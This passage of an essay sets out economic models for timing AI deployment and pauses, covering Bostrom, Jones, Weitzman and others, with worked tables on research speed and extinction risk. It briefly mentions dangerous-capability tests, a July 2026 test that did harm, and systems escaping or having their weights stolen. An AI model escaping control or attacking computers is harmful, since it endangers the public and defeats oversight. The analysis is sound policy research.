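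Some harms would take longer still to appear. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI makes workers more productive immediately but may slow the growth of their skills. A firm that ran a three-month trial would see the gain in output and perhaps nothing else. Discovering such a harm through use may therefore take years, and Gans's assumption that one period of full use gives a certain answer would be far too optimistic.

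Researchers don't always learn more from wider use, either. They often detect an effect by comparing people who use a technology with people who don't, so they need some places to remain without it. If every school adopted AI tutors in the same year, they would have no comparison group. Suppose the chance of exposing harm is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of people using the technology. The chance is zero if nobody or everybody uses it and 100% if half of people do. In the irreversible example, the best first step then falls from 71% to 39%, and its value rises from 5.5 to 7.0.

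In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Altman said that the only appropriate way to address long-term risks that are hard to imagine or model was to "ship product and learn". He may be right that nobody can foresee these risks in a laboratory, but the table above shows that this supports rapid deployment only if people can withdraw the product after they have learned about its risks. Gans seems to recognise this in his Project Syndicate commentary, where he favours small-scale experiments.

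### When researchers have to build the hazard

Some harms can appear without public use, but researchers can study them only by building the dangerous thing, as when a laboratory makes a virus more infectious. A company may have to train its next AI model and give it the chance to attack other people's computers to find out whether it would. The test itself can then do harm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

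Delaying deployment does not remove this hazard. Neither Acemoglu and Lensman's model nor Gans's has a separate stage in which people build the technology before using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes closer, with a model in which a company can learn by waiting or by scaling up a technology, and scaling up can mean development as well as deployment. Waiting delays the gains, while scaling up risks "irreversibly scaling up a dangerous technology". Koh and Sanguanmoo propose limiting how fast a company may scale up.

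The running example needs one more number to cover this case. Let h be the expected damage from building the technology, if it is harmful, before anyone deploys it, for example through an accident, a theft or a test that gets out of control. The comparison that follows is an illustration made for this example, not taken from these economists.

If people build the technology in the first period, study it, and deploy it in the second only if it is harmless, they get 8.5 − 0.15h. If they deploy it at once and irreversibly, they get 5 − 0.15h, since that also requires building it. The hazard of building lowers both values by the same amount, so it affects whether to build the technology at all but not whether to study it before deployment. If h is more than about 57, never building the technology is better than building it for study.

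People could instead put off building the technology and study something weaker, such as an older model or a less infectious virus. Suppose the study is safe and has an even chance of revealing the harm. If it reveals nothing, they build and deploy the full technology in the second period. This plan is worth 5.5 − 0.075h. It gives people less information than studying the real thing, but they build a harmful technology half as often.

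| Expected damage from building a harmful technology (h) | Build now and study it | Study a weaker version first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 5.5 | Build and study |
| 20 | 5.5 | 4 | Build and study |
| 40 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Either |
| 60 | −0.5 | 1 | Study a weaker version |
| 80 | −3.5 | −0.5 | Do not build |

Suppose a harmful system would do damage of 1,000 if it escaped or somebody stole it. An h of 40 then corresponds to a 4% chance of escape or theft during the study. Below 4%, people learn most by building the system and keeping it out of use. Between 4% and about 7%, they should start with a weaker system, and above that they should not build it.

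Studying the weaker version is useful only if it shares the faults of the full one. If it has no chance of revealing them, studying it first is always worth 6 less than building the full version for study. A pause in AI development raises this problem because researchers can study only existing models. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, the pause protects people from it while the pause lasts, but researchers do not find out whether those models would have it.

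In this case, people who agree that deployment should wait can still disagree about research. Some want to build the next system under guard because nobody can study it otherwise. Others don't want it to exist yet because thieves could copy its weights before its developers finish testing it. Better security and safer tests would lower h and narrow this disagreement, and researchers can work on both without building the system.

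## How fast research must be for a delay to pay

When deployment is irreversible and the chance of harm is 15%, waiting is better than deploying at once if study has a 50% chance of exposing the harm, but worse if it has only a 30% chance. The minimum speed at which research justifies a delay is between those figures. Two people who agree about a technology's benefits and dangers may still disagree about a pause, because only one of them thinks research is fast enough.

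### The minimum speed

The calculation below is illustrative and uses the simple two-period model from the running example. Let b be the benefit of one period of use, d the damage a harmful technology does in one period, and p the chance that the technology is harmful. Deployment is irreversible. If people wait one period, research has a chance s of revealing that a harmful technology is harmful, and it never produces a false alarm.

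A period of use is worth b − pd on average, so deploying now is worth 2(b − pd). People who wait get nothing in the first period. In the second they deploy unless the study has found harm. It finds harm with probability ps, and each time it does, it saves them a loss of d − b. Waiting is therefore worth

(b − pd) + ps(d − b).

This is more than 2(b − pd) if the loss that people expect to avoid is larger than the b − pd they give up in the first period:

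s > (b − pd) / (p(d − b)).

In the running example the right side is 2.5/6, or about 42%.

The research speed needed to reach 42% depends on how long each period lasts. If each lasts one year, the speed must be about 0.54 a year, which means an answer takes a little under two years on average. If each lasts five years, 0.11 a year is enough, and an answer can take nine years on average.

The minimum also affects the value of research funding. Waiting for a study with a 40% chance of success is worth 4.9, slightly less than the 5 from deploying now. Funding that raised the chance from 10% to 40% would therefore gain people nothing, because they would still deploy at once. Funding that raised it from 40% to 70% would make waiting worth 6.7, which is 1.7 more than deploying now, but people would gain this only if they waited.

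However fast the research was, it would not justify a delay if people could withdraw the technology at no cost, because they could use it during the study.

### Deploy, wait or let research speed decide

Suppose now that the chance of harm is 10% and the benefit is still 10. The minimum then depends only on the damage:

s > (100 − d) / (d − 10).

| Damage per period (d) | Value of deploying now | Minimum chance that study reveals the harm | Best choice |
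|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | Even 100% is too low | Deploy |
| 55 | 9 | 100% | Deploy |
| 60 | 8 | 80% | Depends on research speed |
| 75 | 5 | 38% | Depends on research speed |
| 90 | 2 | 13% | Depends on research speed |
| 120 | −4 | None needed | Do not deploy yet |

If the damage is below 55, people should deploy now and do any research alongside, because even a study certain to find the harm would not be worth the lost period. But since nobody can withdraw the technology, that research can only help people cope with the damage or choose better next time.

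Between 55 and 100, whether to delay depends on how fast research progresses. In this range, people should favour delay if they expect safety research to go well and deployment if they think it is hopeless, which is nearly the reverse of how people usually talk about the choice.

If the damage is above 100, a period of use loses value on average, so people should hold the technology back however slow research is. Faster research can still bring the technology into use sooner. With damage of 120, for example, a clean result would justify deployment in the second period if the study had more than an 18% chance of finding the harm.

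### What raises or lowers the minimum

The middle range, with damage between 55 and 100, is narrow partly because the example has only two periods, so a delay of one period gives up half of the technology's useful life. An irreversible deployment could last much longer than the delay before it.

If there are n periods in all, waiting for one of them protects people in the other n − 1, and the minimum is

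s > (b − pd) / ((n − 1)p(d − b)).

With 11 periods, the minimum research speed in the running example falls from 42% to about 4%. At a 10% chance of harm, research speed then matters once the damage reaches about 18. A short pause before a very long commitment can therefore be worthwhile even if research will probably find nothing. Discounting would weaken this result, as would rapid progress that made the technology obsolete after a few periods.

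False alarms raise the minimum. If the study wrongly classified 10% of harmless technologies as harmful, people would lose 0.85 on average, and the minimum in the two-period example would rise from 42% to 56%.

The minimum falls to 2.5/7.5, or 33%, if researchers also remove any harm they discover during the delay, so that people can deploy a safe version in the second period. The difference is modest here because avoiding the damage of 50 matters more than recovering the benefit of 10. Repair matters much more when the benefits are very large, as many people expect them to be with advanced AI.

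### When research also makes the technology safer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a choice of this second kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks how long to delay superintelligence when waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people who might have benefited from it die of other causes in the meantime.

A simplified version of his model needs three numbers. Launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety research reduces that risk at a constant rate k, so after t years it is p₀ exp(−kt). Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate m. The chance that someone alive today is still alive at the launch, and survives it, is

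exp(−mt) × (1 − p₀ exp(−kt)).

Let R be the risk that remains at some moment. Waiting slightly longer reduces the risk by kR for each unit of time. It also means that a fraction m of people die first, and of those, 1 − R would have survived a launch. The gain equals the loss when kR = m(1 − R), so the best moment to launch is when

R = m/(m + k).

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. Otherwise the delay is

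t = (1/k) ln(p₀(m + k)/m),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table takes an initial risk of 50% and sets m at 0.025, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of living to the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 a year | 9.2 years | 20% | 64% |
| 1 a year | 3.0 years | 2.4% | 90% |

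At a research rate of 0.01, a year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. At a rate of 1, the risk falls by 63% a year, so little remains after three years. The delay is longest, about 9.3 years, at a rate of roughly 0.08. In the two-period model, the delay had a fixed length, so faster research could only strengthen the case for waiting. When people can choose the length, faster research can also let them end the delay sooner.

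In this model too, research must exceed a minimum speed, because waiting is worthwhile only if k is greater than m(1 − p₀)/p₀. This minimum is 0.025 a year when the initial risk is 50%, 0.14 when it is 15%, and nearly 0.5 when it is 5%. The lower the initial risk, the faster research must reduce it to make up for the deaths during the delay.

### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom cites a similar model, which Binder published in 2021, of when a launch would give humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. In it, m is the yearly chance that something other than the new system, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity. Binder calls this a state risk, because people face it as long as they remain in their present state. The danger from the launch itself is a transition risk.

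The rule for launching is the same, but m is much smaller, since humanity is less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die. If m is 0.1% a year and k is 0.1, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, this takes about 39 years, compared with 9.2 years when m is the ordinary death rate. Both calculations assume the same research speed, so the extra 30 years come entirely from counting the delay's risk to humanity's survival rather than to individual lives.

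Binder noticed that a safety improvement can bring forward a launch that is still too dangerous, because a government that fears for its own survival may act on a larger m than humanity should. If the government puts m at 1% a year, it will launch once the risk falls to about 9%. Suppose the risk is 12% and somebody publishes a safety technique that lowers it to 8%. The government now launches, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. Without the technique, the government would have waited a little longer.

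### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Leaving out people who might be born later matters a great deal when the possible harm is extinction. Bostrom leaves the interests of future people for later work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

He argues that, from this point of view, developing superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. A patient with severe heart disease may reasonably accept a dangerous operation, or postpone it for a while if a better surgeon is on the way.

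His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

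or when x is below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He added that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this calculation, which omits important considerations, including the possibility of waiting.

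### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

His timing model includes the small death rate that would remain after a successful launch and the years people live before launch. The risk at which people should launch becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the results are close to those of the simplified formula.

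| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early makes more sense when research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. Waiting more than a decade is best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is moderate or slow. If the initial risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

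Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI. In Li Gan's model of an AI company, safety research initially removes about 8.6% of the remaining hazard a month. That is roughly a k of 1, which would put AI between the last two rows. But Gan assumed this speed rather than measuring it, and assumed it for a late stage of development.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which usually lengthens the delay in this model because the main benefit of launching is centuries of extra life in the distant future, while the danger is immediate. At a discount rate of 3%, the delay for a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. For a 50% risk and 1% progress, it rises from zero to 29 years. In the running example, by contrast, discounting would favour deployment.

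The effect is smaller if life after a successful launch would also be much better. When Bostrom assumes it would be twice as good, the 11.3 years fall to 6.7 and the 29 years fall back to zero. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

He also allows for people who value an extra decade more when they have 30 years left than when they have 1,390, which makes them more careful. With the same discount rate and a doubling in the quality of life, they wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Even so, the best time to launch comes while there is still about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

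The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the simplified formula, with a 50% risk and a k of 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.5 years. Bostrom argues that the best date would be earlier under a policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off, including the old and the sick.

### Pausing after the system exists

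Research need not make progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to be moderate until somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as roughly the same thing as superintelligence, because until then researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can examine the real thing and use it to help with their work. Progress is very fast for a few months and then slows as they run out of easier problems. He gives these stages numbers:

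| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after it exists | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% |

If AGI were available today and the slower 5% applied, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. These pause lengths recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. A pause of 1.3 years, for example, lasts until the end of the two fast stages and cuts a 50% risk to 26%. The results therefore depend on the assumption that research speeds up once AGI exists, and they are not evidence for it.

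Bostrom also asks what people should do if they can hurry development. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety research meanwhile makes 5% progress a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is then to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it would have without intervention.

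This advice favours slowing deployment but not development. However, the calculation assumes that all the danger from the system arises at launch, so it leaves out any expected damage from building and testing it. Faster development would make that damage happen sooner.

Bostrom allows for part of this problem by changing the background death rate. AI that falls just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or cause a war. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year without AGI, the best pause for a risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, that pause would be 14.9 years.

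Much of the urgency in Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence comes from assuming that people will otherwise keep dying at today's rate. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely other medical research is to extend lives, although he admits that this could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom replied that such research has made slow progress so far. He also wrote that if people and civilisation could become safe in other ways, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

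### Letting tests decide

Most of these calculations assume that people know the initial risk. Bostrom's testing model instead assumes that they consider it equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% when AGI first exists. Safety work then reduces the risk through the same stages as before. Researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

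By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers people's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. One pass is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Repeated tests can identify the very dangerous systems, but they barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With testing, people choose a rule instead of a fixed launch date, such as launching after several passed tests and continuing to work after a failed one. If AGI is available today and the later stage of research progresses at 5% a year, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If that stage progresses at 10% a year, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

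People are better off on average in both cases, as we would expect from Good's theorem when information is free. The gains are small, at 3.6% and 3.0% in the model's units, partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests. He points out that even good tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. A fixed six-month pause that ends regardless of what researchers have found would lose much of this advantage.

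### Pauses that go wrong

These models assume that one person can set the timing, but Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when researchers could learn more. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, capability may jump suddenly when it ends. A pause that governments announce as temporary may also never end.

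He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, which may be too short for the pauses his model favours. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would carry more risk of becoming permanent. For these reasons he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

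### Häggström's criticism

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is not satisfied with that disclaimer. He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead while denying that he recommends it, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis before one that considers future generations. He writes that the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares.

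Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He believes most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. People may care more about their descendants, or about humanity continuing, than about centuries of extra life, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves these preferences out. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives who are already alive, and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since the young also care about the old.

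The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient normally agrees to an operation. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This objection would hold even if every number in the model were right. Replying to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that one can analyse what a choice would mean for people without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may act on the result.

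Häggström is right that the model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. This happens when safety research makes no progress and people do not discount the future. It is one of the model's least robust results, because with a 3% discount rate the best choice in that case is never to launch.

In the same LessWrong discussion, Bostrom wrote that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse overall, though it might be part of a more complex view. Another commenter calculated the effect of departing from it slightly. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people who care only about their own lives is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and they could still expect to live about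 1,000 years.

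## How the severity of the harm changes the answer

In the running example, a society that suffers damage of 50 a period can stop using the technology and make up the loss with later benefits. An extinct society could do neither, so the ability to withdraw the technology would be worth nothing. People also couldn't learn about the harm through use unless smaller accidents revealed it first.

### How much risk could growth justify?

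In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Consumption in the United States has grown by about 2% a year over the past 150 years.

Suppose the yearly risk is 1%. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. A 1% risk of losing a year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

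How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c times consumption, where c is consumption relative to today's. This reaches ten when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. At γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1 times consumption, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher than today's. People should stop after 4.5 years in that case, having taken a 4% risk.

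If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start and people should never run the AI, whichever γ applies. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show that doubling the yearly risk can change the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

### AI that lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

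| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can do only a limited amount of good for a person, which is why even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk at γ = 2. Extra years of life do not run into this limit, so halving the death rate makes a much larger difference than any amount of wealth.

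With the running example's 15% chance of harm and γ at 2, people should refuse an AI that only made them richer and accept one that also doubled their lifespans. Many AI researchers' estimates fall in the same range. A later paper by Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Two people who accept such an estimate could still disagree about deployment because they expect different medical gains from AI.

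The model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until people can lower the risk, and to apply his calculation once they can lower it no further. A risk below the figure in the table therefore does not by itself justify deployment today.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and considers how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

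His main case has a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. By his approximate rule, the best level would fall to zero if spending were one-fifth as effective as in the main case. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so the 15.8% figure is much less certain than the general point that even a small risk to everyone alive can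 justify a large budget.

Together, the two papers give some support to deploying AI while funding research when the risk is about 1%. At γ = 2, a 1% risk is below the 4.9% that growth alone would justify, but reducing it is still worth a great deal. If the risk is 10%, funding research would not be enough to justify deployment unless the research greatly lowered the risk or AI also lengthened lives.

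### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones's calculations depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that when people are unsure of the probabilities, the most extreme outcomes can dominate the decision.

Expected damage can be finite or infinite when the distribution of damage is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose there is a 1% chance of damage of 100, a 0.1% chance of 1,000, a 0.01% chance of 10,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected damage, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold increase in damage instead made the outcome 20 times less likely, the possibilities would add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. The second total is finite because probability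 falls sufficiently faster than damage rises.

Weitzman showed how ignorance can produce fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but people don't know how wide it is. They have to estimate the width from limited observations and allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve with fat tails. More observations help mostly with the middle of the curve, because extreme events are too rare to provide much data.

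He combined this with the assumption that consumption becomes increasingly valuable as people get closer to having none. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then has no limit, and people would give up nearly everything today to secure it. He called this the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle". Unlike maximin, it follows from maximising expected utility, so it needs no special rule for cautious people.

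Weitzman did not recommend giving up everything. He made the result finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, which depends on a number λ. This is the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With γ at 2, his equations imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and a λ of 1,000, the share is 5/6, or 83%. It falls to 33% if λ is 100, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. λ is presumably higher for an entire civilisation than for individuals, but nobody knows by how much.

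### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. The tails must be very fat, or people must be extremely averse to risk, because fat tails alone are not enough, as the second series above shows. The theorem also requires the harm from losing all consumption to be infinite. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If the harm were infinite, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million.

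He also looked for evidence about the tails. Ice core data suggested to him that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, severe falls in output were common, but the worst were not frequent enough to produce the dismal result at normal levels of risk aversion. This part of his reply is hard to apply to advanced AI, which has no comparable record.

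Another of his objections does apply. The theorem doesn't include policies, so it doesn't show what any policy would achieve. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of asteroid policy. Similarly, if a delay didn't change the chance of an AI catastrophe, the delay would be no more valuable for a worse catastrophe.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that the value of an extra unit of consumption may become very large, but not infinite, as people approach starvation. Any upper limit on that value removes the infinite result, and thin tails can then even justify more action than fat ones.

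Pindyck compares two temperature distributions, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1% with the fat tail and 0.7% with the thin one. If the value of extra consumption stops rising at 5°C, his formulas put its expected value at 10.4 times today's with the thin tail and 7.9 times with the fat one. If it stops rising at 15°C, the expected value is 13 times today's with the thin tail and 17 times with the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution can give the higher value because it puts more weight on moderate warming. Pindyck still thinks that people facing a near-existential threat that is "not totally improbable" should act if they can reduce it, whether or not the distribution has a fat tail.

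In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to an earlier version of that critique, Weitzman (2009) accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity. The result is then a large number that depends on where they put the limit, as the range from 33% to 98% illustrates. He thought they should tell policymakers about this dependence instead of offering a precise answer. He also rejected the idea that people could wait and correct their course later, because about a fifth of the carbon dioxide they emit is still in the atmosphere after 1,000 years.

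The replies show that ignorance about extremes need not make the expected loss infinite, but they give no reason to trust calculations that leave the extremes out. Choosing the limit is at least as hard for AI as it is for the climate.

### Existing people and future generations

The limit depends partly on whose losses count. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP includes only losses to people alive today. If he adds one future generation of the same size, the figure rises to 29.5%.

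Counting all future generations can change the answer much more. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, and that every year of delay loses some of them. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the most total well-being, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed, because extinction would lose all of those future lives and delay only a small share.

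If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of that future, so it would justify a delay of that length. Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only existing people, gives delays of a few months or years for many of the same choices.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The increase depends on the assumption that AI must be launched now or never. If people could wait for a safer system, later generations would still get the longer lives, and an early launch would gain them little.

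Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lower the acceptable risks.

It is hard to base public policy on the interests of people who may live millions of years from now. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that doing so would require reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government could not demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

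### Could a tiny probability stop anything?

A critic may object that this reasoning would stop any technology. If extinction counts as a loss of a trillion in the running example, a one in 100 billion chance of it cancels the benefit of 10. Someone could imagine an extinction scenario that likely for almost any invention.

One reply is that many of the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" when its probability is between 0% and 5%. Most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, fall in that range. This reply works for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but not for someone who puts it at one in a billion.

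For much smaller probabilities, the answer depends on whether the loss has a limit. In Weitzman's formula with λ at 1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe justifies giving up only a millionth of consumption. If λ were a trillion, to account for an immense number of future people, the same chance would justify giving up 99.9%. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who puts no limit on the loss, but much weaker against Jones or Pindyck, who limit it.

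Sunstein's point that caution carries its own risks also applies to tiny probabilities. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction might also have a two-in-a-million chance of preventing it, for example by helping doctors contain a pandemic. Giving extinction more weight would then strengthen the case for using the AI. Pindyck argues that people cannot judge each possible catastrophe as if it were the only threat. If 12 possible catastrophes each seemed worth 10% of GDP to prevent, preventing them all would take 120% of GDP.

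Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and answered that people should judge each case by what they know about it. He was less worried about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations and few of them spread. Astronomers know enough about asteroids to say that a huge impact is extremely unlikely. By contrast, nobody has seen greenhouse gases rise this fast before. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other possible disasters on a similar scale, though he found climate change more worrying.

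By his test, AI far more capable than people is closer to the climate case than to the crop case, because nobody has experience with it. Even then, as Hopster argued, people need some reason to think the catastrophe could happen.

### What research must show before release

If the expected damage exceeds the benefit, people should keep the technology out of use at first, however fast research is, unless they could learn enough from limited use to justify its risks. At a 15% chance of harm, the expected damage exceeds the benefit when the damage is above about 67 per period.

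To release the technology later, they need evidence that brings the probability of harm below the break-even point, which is 10 divided by the damage. The table shows how good that evidence must be if the probability starts at 15% and studies never raise false alarms. The last column gives the number of independent studies that must find no harm, if each has a 50% chance of detecting the harm if it exists.

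| Damage per period | Break-even chance of harm | How likely a single study must be to expose the harm | Clean results needed from weaker studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 94.3% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.4% | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 99.994% | 15 |

The 15 clean results must come from independent studies. If the studies all miss the same kind of fault, the last 14 add almost nothing. For the most severe harms, researchers may therefore have to understand how a system works or build safeguards that would hold even if it were harmful.

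If nobody does that research, people who slow a technology because it might be catastrophic must either go without it permanently or eventually release it knowing no more than they did at the start.

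## When slowing down is costly or hard to undo

Slowing a technology's deployment can also have irreversible effects. Most of the examples so far assume that people who hold a technology back can release it as soon as they learn that it is harmless, but a government may keep a restriction after it has stopped being useful, or a competitor may deploy the technology anyway. Some people will also die waiting for the benefits.

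### Irreversible damage and irreversible policies

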